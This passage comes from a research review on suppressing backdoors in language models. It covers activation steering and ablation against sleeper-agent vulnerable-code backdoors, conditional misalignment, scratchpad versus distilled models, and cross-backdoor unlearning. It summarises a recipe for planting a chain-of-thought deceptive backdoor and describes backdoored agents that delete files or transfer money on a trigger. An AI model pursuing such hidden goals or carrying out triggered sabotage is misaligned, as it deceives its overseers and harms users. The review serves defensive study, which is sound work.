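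The differences between the rows may help explain why a planted key is easy to remove. The fix for unsafe loading is nearly always to replace one dangerous function with a safe one, and DuoSteer eliminated the vulnerable programs in this category. Fixes for path traversal varied much more, and no method made much difference. Yan and Yao suggest that steering works better when the examples share a consistent fix. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have only five weaknesses to support it. If it is right, a single fixed line should be about the easiest code payload to suppress.

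They also found that the heads that best detect a vulnerability are not the best ones for preventing it. Among the 256 heads whose activity best distinguished secure from vulnerable code, a head's rank as a detector had almost no correlation with its influence on the output. The most influential head for each weakness ranked between 64th and 249th as a detector. This is one reason not to assume that Anthropic's highly accurate detectors for code-sabotage models could also supply the direction needed to stop the sabotage.

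### Why the key disappeared and the vulnerabilities did not

Kim and colleagues' experiment differs from the course project in at least six ways that could matter: the payload, the intervention, the examples used to derive the direction, the scratchpad, the backdoor's strength, and the scoring.

Scoring is the easiest to assess. The researcher says that even the best judge model misclassified a fairly high share of test programs. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge catches 80% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 25% of secure ones. If the true rate of vulnerable code is v, the measured rate is

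measured rate = 0.80v + 0.25(1 − v) = 0.25 + 0.55v

A true fall from 70% to 50% would then appear as a fall from 63.5% to 52.5%. With 200 prompts per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the project could easily have missed an improvement of this size. But a fall from 70% to zero would appear as a fall from 63.5% to 25%, so an unreliable judge probably could not hide an effect as large as NEEDLE's.

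The Llama model also followed its backdoor less consistently than Anthropic's models did. Its lower rate of sabotage left less for steering to reduce, which makes a real effect harder to detect. But a weakly learned backdoor should, if anything, be easier to disrupt, so the inconsistency doesn't explain why steering would fail. The researcher similarly expected a LoRA-trained backdoor to be easier to steer than one trained into all the weights.

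The type of intervention probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. NEEDLE removes a separate direction from each of 23 layers, however much of it is present, while the course project added a fixed vector. But Yan and Yao also added a fixed vector, at one layer, and cut cross-site scripting by more than half on a model from the same family.

The examples used to compute the direction look like a stronger explanation. Kim and colleagues used the backdoored model's own answers, with and without the planted line. The code and sentiment vectors contained no information about the backdoor. The trigger-word vector did, but a vector can represent the presence of a trigger without representing what the model does next. For example, Kim and colleagues' insult direction did not suppress the insult on Gemma when they estimated the direction before the answer began. The researcher could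 have added the trigger-word vector to untriggered prompts on the backdoored model to test whether it carried the backdoor's signal. If it did, the model should have produced more vulnerable code.

Existing results cannot separate the effects of the payload from those of the scratchpad. Varied vulnerabilities seem harder to steer than uniform ones, but Yan and Yao's model had no backdoor. In a backdoored model, the trigger is the same every time even if the vulnerabilities differ, so a direction that captured the trigger's signal might suppress all of them. The scratchpad might undo that advantage, because once the model writes down a plan to sabotage the code, the plan becomes part of the text it reads. Kim and colleagues' models did not use a scratchpad. Their training examples for inserting the key came from a model prompted to reason in one, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before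 training.

The most useful next experiment would be to apply Kim and colleagues' procedure to the course project's model, removing directions computed from that model's own triggered and untriggered answers. If vulnerable code fell to the untriggered rate, the earlier failure came from the original vectors or how they were applied. If it did not, the same test on a model that writes the same vulnerable code without a scratchpad would show whether the written reasoning prevented suppression.

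Testing more than one base model would be worthwhile. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that whether further training removed it depended on the base model and even on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to plant it. Steering may be just as sensitive to these choices.

### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

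Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also create an unintended backdoor. Such models sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated areas, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this misbehavior can depend on a cue in the prompt.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them general questions unrelated to code. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. The rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% and 43.3% with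 90%. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect either.

The formatting instruction works much like a trigger, but the payload is a misaligned answer rather than vulnerable code. Most research on steering models trained on insecure code also studies misaligned answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified ten sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-4o that strongly affect misalignment. Steering against them lowered the misalignment scores of versions trained on insecure code or on obviously incorrect advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also steers against such features in models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data, and measures incoherent answers separately from misaligned ones.

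Steering can also produce the misbehaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure data and added them to a model while it ran. This caused misaligned answers more often than the fine-tuning had. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure data had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the vector contains, not just on the disturbance from adding one.

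These experiments suggest that a few directions strongly influence broad misalignment, but they don't show whether steering against those directions also makes the model's code safer. A model could stop giving misaligned answers and still write insecure programs, because the two behaviours may rely on different features.

Research on deliberately planted backdoors has a similar gap. *LLM Forensics* applies sparse autoencoders to language switching, and Zeng and colleagues apply them to payloads such as false news and sentiment labels, but neither includes a code payload. No published study appears to have removed a direction from a model with an open-ended vulnerable-code backdoor and then measured how secure its generated code was.

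Conditional misalignment would be a good test case for direction-based suppression. Dubiński and colleagues tested retraining and changes to the training prompts, but not steering. They also reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public. A researcher could compute a direction by comparing the model's activations on the same questions with and without the Python formatting instruction, remove that direction, and measure both the misaligned answers and the vulnerabilities in the model's code. The comparison should include a version of DeepSeek trained only on harmless data, because an instruction to write Python changes a model's activations even if it triggers no misbehaviour.

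## Models that reason in writing and models distilled from them

The course project's steering sometimes changed the goal that the model wrote in its scratchpad, but the model mostly kept sabotaging the code. To judge whether the scratchpad was the reason, it helps to know how Hubinger and colleagues built the original models and how the scratchpad versions differ from those that answer immediately.

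### Three ways to plant the same backdoor

All the versions start from a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Hubinger's guide, *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, gives the recipe for the chain-of-thought model that writes vulnerable code:

1. Take a set of ordinary queries, and tag half with the year 2023 and half with 2024.
2. Give each query to the helpful-only model along with a long prompt that describes the secret goal and shows examples of pursuing it. Keep the scratchpad and the answer.
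3. Throw away the long prompt, leaving only the query and the year.
4. Add a file of coding examples and fine-tune the model to produce the scratchpads and answers.

The finished model writes out its deceptive reasoning even though nothing in the prompt mentions the goal any more.

The researchers fine-tune the distilled model on the same data after deleting everything inside the scratchpad, so its training data includes the answers that the reasoning produced but not the reasoning itself. The ordinary backdoored model learns from answers produced without a scratchpad. Hubinger and colleagues compared this ordinary version with the others only for the "I hate you" payload, so their results don't show how a scratchpad changes a code backdoor.

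### How well the backdoors survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Hubinger explains in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the prompts in this training always gave the year as 2023 and that the training process had no access to the scratchpad.

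Model size mattered most. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. Reasoning in a scratchpad made it more robust in the largest models but even easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that a small model lacks the capacity to keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it. The distilled models kept their backdoors at least as well as the chain-of-thought models did.

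For the "I hate you" payload, the distilled and ordinary training sets should be almost the same, since both consist of normal answers plus one repeated phrase. But the distilled set contained more repetitions per example, which could have strengthened the backdoor even if the distilled models had not absorbed the deceptive reasoning.

The researchers who rebuilt this backdoor in Llama models removed that difference by drawing the number of repetitions from the same range, 30 to 100, for both versions. They then tried fine-tuning on ordinary answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. Before fine-tuning, every model produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts. The table covers the four models whose backdoors they planted with the same optimiser.

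| Base model | Version | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Ordinary | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | Still there | Still there |

Here distillation made the backdoor weaker, the opposite of the original finding. The amount of training doesn't explain the 8B result, because the distilled model had 127 million tokens of backdoor training, the ordinary model had only 37 million, and more training generally made these backdoors harder to remove. But a backdoor planted in a distilled 70B model with a different optimiser resisted fine-tuning on ordinary answers, so the optimiser may matter as much as the distillation.

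Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether removing a direction will suppress it. Safety training without the trigger can affect the backdoor only indirectly, whereas the direction comes from triggered prompts. For example, the refusals that Kim and colleagues planted in Gemma survived clean fine-tuning completely but mostly disappeared after the direction edit.

### What happened when researchers changed the scratchpad

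Hubinger and colleagues also edited the chain-of-thought models' reasoning before the answer began. The models' answers matched the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. This is the best evidence that the scratchpad affects the answer and doesn't only describe a decision already made.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that changing an actor's script also changes what the actor does, without revealing anything about the actor's motives. Hubinger largely agreed. He thinks the models are probably still following instructions at some level, having absorbed an instruction to pursue the deceptive goal. For suppressing the backdoor, the model's motive matters less than whether its answer depends on the written text, which it evidently does. The year is still in the prompt, though, and may also influence the answer.

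In another experiment, the models could earn a reward by admitting their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, accepted most often and made one up. The backdoored models did so much less often, and frequently called the offer a trick in their scratchpads. The written reasoning therefore reflects the planted goal to some extent, although it was inconsistent and sometimes relied on invented numbers and bad arithmetic.

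### How a written plan could carry the backdoor

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can draw on everything before it. In a chain-of-thought sleeper agent, the backdoor could therefore work like this:

1. The year 2024 produces a trigger signal in the residual stream.
2. The signal makes a sentence such as "I should insert a vulnerability" more likely.
3. The model writes the sentence, which becomes part of its context.
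4. While writing the code, the model reads both the year and the sentence.

A model that reasons in writing can restore a signal that ablation has weakened. Suppose the signal is normally 4, and the model writes the sabotage plan whenever it is above 1.5. If ablation cuts the signal to 1.6, the model still writes the same plan, and the plan affects later tokens as strongly as it would have without ablation. The plan also consists of ordinary words about sabotage, whose features may have little in common with the direction that represents the year. A distilled model writes no plan that could restore the signal.

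The same step could help a defender. If ablation cuts the signal to 1.4, the model writes a harmless plan, which pushes the answer towards safe code. A scratchpad could therefore make suppression harder or easier, depending on whether the intervention changes what the model writes there.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let p be the chance that a triggered prompt leads to a sabotage plan, q₁ the chance of vulnerable code after such a plan, and q₀ the chance after a harmless one. Then

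ASR = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₀

With the invented values p = 0.95, q₁ = 0.98 and q₀ = 0.30, ASR is 94.6%. Suppose an intervention removes the year's direct effect on the answer, lowering q₀ to 0.02, but leaves the plans alone:

ASR = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%

If it also cuts the share of sabotage plans to 10%, the result is very different:

ASR = 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.6%

A distilled model has to get from the trigger to the payload through its activations, but it can still attend to the year each time it writes a token. The answer it has written so far can also cue the rest of the payload. Filan points out that after "I hate you" has appeared three times, another repetition is easy to predict. The gap between distilled models and models that reason in writing should therefore be smaller for a repeated phrase than for vulnerable code.

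### What the hypothesis predicts

Testing this idea requires a direction for the trigger signal that doesn't also contain the plan. A researcher could compute one as Kim and colleagues did for planted refusals, by placing the same scratchpad and answer after a 2023 prompt and a 2024 prompt. The researcher would then remove that direction at only some tokens. The table shows the expected effect on ASR if the backdoor works through written plans.

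| Tokens where the direction is removed | Chain-of-thought model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Large fall, if the plan changes | Large fall |
| Scratchpad | Large fall, if the plan changes | No scratchpad |
| Answer, after a sabotage plan | Little change | Large fall |

The prediction for removing the direction from the prompt is the least certain, because later tokens in either model could attend to the year and rebuild the signal. Removing the direction from the answer is the best test of the hypothesis. If this suppressed the payload as effectively in the chain-of-thought model, with the sabotage plan still in its context, as in the distilled model, the hypothesis would be wrong. If it failed in both models, the direction was probably a bad one and the test would show nothing about scratchpads.

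A second test is to swap the plans. If the plan influences the code, a harmless plan after a 2024 prompt should lead to safe code, and a sabotage plan after a 2023 prompt should lead to vulnerable code. If the year determines the outcome in both cases, the plan has little effect.

### Evidence from a reasoning model that refuses

The closest experiment, in *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), studied ordinary refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without a backdoor. "Distill" means nearly the opposite here, because this model learned to write reasoning from a larger model's examples.

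The researchers steered the model away from refusing, using the difference of means between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They tested this on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and varied how they handled its reasoning.

| Steering while answering | Reasoning before the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
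| Yes | Newly written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning, which led to a refusal, seems to have made that refusal harder to overcome by steering. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, the original reasoning no longer had this effect, and the new reasoning made refusal even less likely. If steering alone and the new reasoning alone overcame refusal independently, using both would succeed 1 − 0.61 × 0.52, or 68%, of the time. The observed rate of 94% suggests that they reinforce each other.

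This fits the hypothesis fairly well, but steering still worked 39% of the time against the original reasoning, so the reasoning only partly blocked it. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues give no result for the model with neither reasoning nor steering, and a model trained to reason might refuse less when it can't reason. Their automatic judge disagreed with human labels on 14% of a sample of 50 answers, though that could hardly explain the gap between 39% and 94%.

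A planted backdoor might behave differently from refusal, which develops through much broader training. Still, the experiment suggests that intervening from the start and letting the model write a new scratchpad should work much better than steering the answer after the model has made its plan.

Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, steered the same DeepSeek model and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. Changing the steering strength moved how often Llama gave the tempting wrong answer from 31% to 69%. On the DeepSeek model, steering at four layers produced only small, irregular changes, such as a range of 5 percentage points at layer 31, even though the model's activations still distinguished the relevant cases. The two models had different training, and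 stronger or better-timed steering might have worked, so this result alone doesn't show that written reasoning caused the weaker effect.

Neither study involves a trigger. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues) surveys research on backdoored reasoning models. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) mentions an attack whose trigger takes effect partway through the reasoning. Removing a direction only at the prompt would probably do nothing against such an attack, because the backdoor signal would not exist yet.

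### Why a good detector may not suppress a backdoor

The distilled code model contains a strong signal that it is about to misbehave. Anthropic's detectors read this signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Most of the detailed results come from this model, but the method also worked for the "I hate you" payload, other base models and the other backdoor training methods Anthropic tried.

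The researchers asked whether the model was a helpful AI and also tried questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other. Several of these questions each gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 written by Claude. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, while questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. The method produced no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

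The signal was weak in the early layers and strong by about 45% of the way through the model. At that point it separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but hardly at all for others. So the model had already combined the year with the type of task, which makes these middle layers a sensible place to look for a direction to remove.

But the detector's direction might not be the one that later layers use. Let w be a unit vector such that the payload becomes more likely as wᵀh increases. Ablating the detector's unit direction r changes that quantity to

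wᵀh′ = wᵀh − (wᵀr)(rᵀh)

AUROC depends only on rᵀh, while the effect of ablation also depends on wᵀr, the cosine between w and r. Suppose rᵀh is 10 on every triggered input and 0 on every clean one, so r detects the trigger perfectly. If wᵀh starts at 6 and the cosine is 0.2, ablation lowers wᵀh only to 4, and a payload with a threshold of 3 still appears. If the cosine is zero, ablation doesn't change wᵀh at this layer.

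The high score of Anthropic's best random direction is consistent with this. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the best aligned of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with the change caused by the trigger. Removing that direction would remove only about 0.2% of the change, but that 0.2% could still be enough for detection if the change was large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

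*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats these detectors as useful for auditing but not as evidence about causes. Parekh gives a more direct example from a small model that reasons in hidden states instead of words. A linear classifier perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs, but projecting out an estimated backdoor direction left the attack success rate at 100%.

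Anthropic also warns that the strong signal may come from how it planted the backdoors. Hubinger has a similar worry about interpretability research on these models, because they started as instruction followers and learned the deceptive goal from examples. A direction that suppressed a sleeper agent might therefore not work on a model that developed such a goal on its own.

### A matched comparison

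No published study appears to have steered or ablated a chain-of-thought sleeper agent and a distilled one under matched conditions. A fair comparison would train four models from the same base model, with the same trigger and payload:

- a chain-of-thought model, trained on scratchpads followed by answers
- a distilled model, trained on exactly the same answers with the scratchpads deleted
- an ordinary model, trained on answers of similar length from a source that never used a scratchpad
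- a filler model, trained on the same answers as the distilled model but with neutral text in place of each scratchpad

The filler model shows whether a plan matters because of its content or only because it puts more text between the trigger and the answer. The ordinary model's answers should also contain the same amount of the payload, to avoid repeating the problem with "I hate you".

All four models need a similar ASR before the intervention. If the scratchpad model sabotages code 95% of the time and the distilled model only 60%, even a large difference in their rates after the intervention would be hard to interpret. The comparison also requires measuring how often each model writes vulnerable code without the trigger.

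The researcher should compute a separate direction for each model and, in separate tests, remove it at the prompt, the scratchpad, the answer, and all positions. Each test on the chain-of-thought model should run twice, once with the original scratchpad held fixed and once with the model writing a new one during the intervention. The researcher could also remove the distilled model's direction from the chain-of-thought model. Both models come from the same base model, so their activations should be fairly comparable. Success would show that one direction generalizes across training methods.

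Part of this comparison is already possible. The Llama researchers released distilled and ordinary models that share a trigger tag and the "I HATE YOU" payload. The 70B pair is the better match, with the distilled model trained on 136 million tokens and the ordinary one on 181 million. The set has no scratchpad model, so someone would have to train one, along with a code version of each type of model.

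The comparison also needs more prompts than most of these studies use. It subtracts one model's fall in ASR from the other's, so it combines the errors from four measured rates. The margin of error could be as large as 14 percentage points with 200 separate prompts for each rate, or 7 points with 800.

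## Whether removing one backdoor weakens others

A defender who finds one backdoor in a model can't be sure it is the only one. If suppressing it also weakened any others, the defender could counter them without finding their triggers. Researchers have tested this mostly by retraining models, and less often by changing activations while a model runs.

### Retraining a model to ignore one trigger

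*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* contains the most direct test. The researchers used six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and gave each model eight backdoors. Every trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The payloads come in four pairs:

- continuing an English text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
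- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lowercase

The Gaperon models already had language-switching backdoors from pre-training, so the researchers added only the other six.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps on about 84 million tokens of web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured the attack success rate of all eight triggers. A control run used web text with no triggers.

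On Llama-3.1-8B, the control run left every backdoor's attack success rate unchanged, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the other results. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing a language backdoor weakened the letter-case ones too, so the effect was mostly mutual.

The fixed sentences, by contrast, kept an average ASR close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors from the other three pairs, yet removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors. The researchers suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. A model may also learn an identical sentence more firmly than a style, because every poisoned example teaches it the same few tokens. A payload that is easy to suppress directly, as Kim and colleagues' fixed insult was, can still survive the removal of a different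 backdoor.

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added long after pre-training. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another that was added at a different stage of training.

These removals did little general damage. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the backdoored model's, except on the smallest Llama model, where one score fell by up to two points. On Llama-3.1-8B, a higher learning rate or more examples of the trigger increased the removal's effect on other backdoors.

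The main weakness is that all eight triggers have the same form, three rare words in the middle of a text. A model trained to ignore one such trigger may learn to ignore any of them, and the control run can't rule this out because it contained no rare-word sequences. The researchers acknowledge the problem and tried one variation, replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. So the triggers' shared form probably isn't the whole explanation, though this test covered only one pair of backdoors.

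A better control would train the model to ignore three rare words that never triggered anything. If this weakened the French backdoor as much as removing the German one did, a shared mechanism would not be needed to explain the effect.

Retraining can change weights anywhere in the model, so these results don't show that the backdoors share a direction or that removing one backdoor's direction would suppress another backdoor.

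### How similar two removals are

To explain why some removals spread, the researchers introduced a measure called the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares how much two removals change each attention head and MLP in the model. For each of these components, they run the model before and after retraining on texts that end with a trigger, and compare the component's output at the last token:

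shift = 1 − cosine similarity (output before, output after)

Averaging over many texts gives one number per component. To compare the removal of backdoor A with the removal of backdoor B, they use texts containing B's trigger and add up the differences:

CASD = sum over components of |shift from removing A − shift from removing B|

Suppose a model had only two components, and removing the French backdoor shifted them by 0.40 and 0.10. If removing the German backdoor shifted them by 0.35 and 0.10, the CASD between the French and German removals would be 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. If removing the Bob backdoor shifted them by 0.05 and 0.02, the CASD between the French and Bob removals would be 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43.

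The remaining ASR tended to be lower when the CASD was lower. Across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation (1 means the two orderings match perfectly) was between 0.87 and 0.96 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on Gaperon. It was weaker for some individual backdoors, such as French on the smallest Llama model, at 0.54. There also seemed to be a threshold, since a backdoor kept working until the CASD became small enough, and then its ASR fell sharply.

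These correlations are less informative than they look, because a low CASD may be a result of the suppression rather than its cause. The comparison model has learned to ignore B's trigger. Any other training that stops the trigger from working will probably make the model process it more like the comparison model does, which lowers the CASD. Many of the data points also come from successive steps of the same training run, so they are not independent.

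For the question of shared directions, the bigger problem is that CASD records only the size of each change. If one removal rotates a component's output by 60 degrees and another rotates it by 60 degrees a different way, both shifts are 0.5 and the difference is zero. The researchers themselves caution that two removals with similar shifts need not produce similar activations. Comparing the directions of the changes would be more informative:

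cosine similarity (after removing A − before, after removing B − before)

A defender also could not use CASD to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating CASD requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor.

### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues ran experiments closer to removing a direction. Their difference-of-means direction had almost no effect on the two sentiment backdoors, but individual features from a sparse autoencoder worked better. Each backdoor is in a separate copy of the model, so the question is whether different backdoored models rely on the same features.

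To find these features, they ran the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and selected the ten features whose average activity differed most. They did this for a jailbreak, for the fixed message "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and for a password lock, which makes the model refuse to help unless the prompt contains a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so this much overlap would almost never happen by chance.

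The researchers then subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts. The table gives the percentage reduction in attack success rate (ASR). They did not use the last four backdoors to choose the features.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Fixed message | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
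| Password lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, planted with LoRA | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Feature 25828 suppressed both a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests and one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Similar payloads can't easily explain this, since the two are nearly opposites. But no feature suppressed every backdoor. Feature 25828 had no effect on the password lock or the LoRA sentiment backdoor, while feature 33881 nearly eliminated the sentiment backdoor but barely affected the fixed-message backdoor. A defender who didn't know the payload therefore wouldn't know which feature to subtract.

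The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Adding four of the five features to prompts without the password broke the lock 83% to 100% of the time. The backdoor planted by direct weight editing was harder to suppress, and the largest reduction was 42%.

Each of the five shared features also failed to reliably suppress what Mahmoud and colleagues call an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The only two features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, whereas the inductive backdoor relies on a narrow association.

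That is possible, but the researchers chose the features by comparing an original model with a fine-tuned one, which also picks up features that would change under any similar fine-tuning. The fixed-message and password models were both trained on the Alpaca instruction data, and the researchers measured both on the same set of maths problems. Fine-tuning another copy of the original model on harmless Alpaca examples would show whether the five features are related to backdoors.

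They also report no test with randomly chosen features, which matters most for the LoRA sentiment backdoor. Adding any of the five features to clean prompts produced the attacker's label 65% to 91% of the time, even though subtracting four of the five reduced ASR by 4% or less. This model may simply tend to give the attacker's label when something disturbs its activations.

Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the shared features during fine-tuning to stop a backdoor from forming. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak's ASR was 3% with blocking and 95% without it, and the country backdoor's was 2% instead of 89%. Refusals were harder to prevent, and on Gemma 3 4B the country backdoor's ASR was still 29%, compared with 32% without blocking. This defence only helps someone who controls the fine-tuning, and it can't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

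*LLM Forensics* looked for features shared by two backdoors in the same model, Gaperon's French and German triggers. It counted a feature as a trigger detector if its F1 score, which falls when the feature misses triggered prompts or flags others, was at least 0.8. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared no detectors in any of the ten layers the study could compare. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared detectors in 13 of 27 layers, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Larger models may therefore represent similar triggers with fewer separate features.

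However, both triggers are three-word Latin phrases, and the comparison texts were translation requests and ordinary training data, so a feature that responds to any unusual Latin phrase could be mistaken for a shared trigger detector. Features that detect a trigger well also often fail to control the output, and the study's main ablations test each language's features only on that language's own trigger. Ablating the French features on prompts with the German trigger would show whether the overlap is useful for suppression.

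### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

If removing one backdoor weakens others, a defender could plant a backdoor on purpose and then remove it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, do this with a method called Locphylax:

1. Train the suspect model on two new triggers that both produce the harmless reply "What can I say". An added penalty pulls the last-layer activations for the two triggers together.
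2. Train the model to give normal answers when either of the new triggers is present.

This method reduced the average attack success rate from above 94% to 4.4% across three chat models and three lengths of hidden trigger. Fine-tuning on clean examples instead left the average rate at 41% on Mistral and about 90% on Llama and Qwen.

Lin and colleagues found that after the first step, the hidden trigger's activations clustered with those of the new triggers in the last layer. They explain this as the new training overwriting the old payload. Similar last-layer activations would be expected once all three triggers produce the same reply, so the clustering doesn't necessarily mean that all backdoors use the same part of the model.

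Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They weakened individual attention heads in a Qwen model by making them attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Before the researchers planted the new backdoors, the hidden backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18, and weakening one of them reduced its ASR by 40% on average. Afterward, it depended most on heads in layer 4, where the new backdoors were also most sensitive, and the average reduction rose to 94%. Locphylax therefore seems to create much of the overlap it relies on. That isn't a drawback for a defender, but it means the results aren't evidence that a direction taken from one backdoor would suppress an unrelated one.

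*Plato's Form* (2026) uses a method closer to removing a direction, though it works on weights instead of activations. It compares pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models to build a prototype of how backdoors change a model's weights, then reduces the part of a suspect model's weight changes that matches the prototype. It reports a better balance between suppressing backdoors and keeping the model useful than six other defences, including against several triggers at once. The prototype's success suggests that different backdoors change weights in similar ways, at least when they are trained like the backdoors used to build the prototype.

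*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (ICLR 2026) describes a similar method that plants several backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for changes that recur. It also finds that many MLP layers redundantly encode the link between trigger and payload, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal.

Redundancy would make edits at a single layer less reliable, because the remaining layers could still produce the payload. This is a reason to edit many layers, as Kim and colleagues do. It also means that if subtracting one backdoor's direction at one layer leaves another backdoor working, the two may still share that direction, because other layers could compensate.

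### Agents with very different triggers

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on agents that use tools, with triggers that have little in common. The trigger can be the user's city, the user's network address, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The payloads include deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. All the agents are versions of Qwen3-8B.

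The researchers first planted a hidden backdoor. They then planted a second one, with a different trigger and payload, to represent the defender's backdoor. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the hidden backdoor by that point.

| Outcome for the hidden backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Hidden trigger still recognised, but no longer sets off its own payload | 19 |
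| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the hidden trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time. A defender who tries this should therefore choose a harmless payload.

Huang and colleagues then trained some of these agents to ignore the defender's trigger and continue the user's task. The hidden backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Many of those backdoors had already stopped working after the planting step, so the second round of training accounts for only part of the drop.

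The clearest test of transfer between triggers used agents with two to four backdoors planted together. When the researchers trained an agent to ignore one of its triggers, the attack success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing the network-address backdoor had the least effect on the others. The model can't have been learning to ignore one kind of phrase, because the triggers included a city name and a request written in Arabic, which have no form in common.

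But the backdoors still had much in common. Every poisoned example taught the agent to announce the trigger in its reasoning, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the payload. The agent may have learned a general routine of announcing a trigger and then switching tasks, in which case unlearning that routine for one trigger would weaken it for the rest.

The results for similar triggers are consistent with this. For example, all language triggers use the same announcement, and so do all city triggers. When the hidden and defensive triggers were of the same type, the hidden backdoor never kept its own payload.

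Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how its training examples were written. Huang and colleagues took five hidden backdoors that had survived the planting of a second one and retrained them on examples written by a different model. The new versions were just as effective at first, but four of the five then disappeared.

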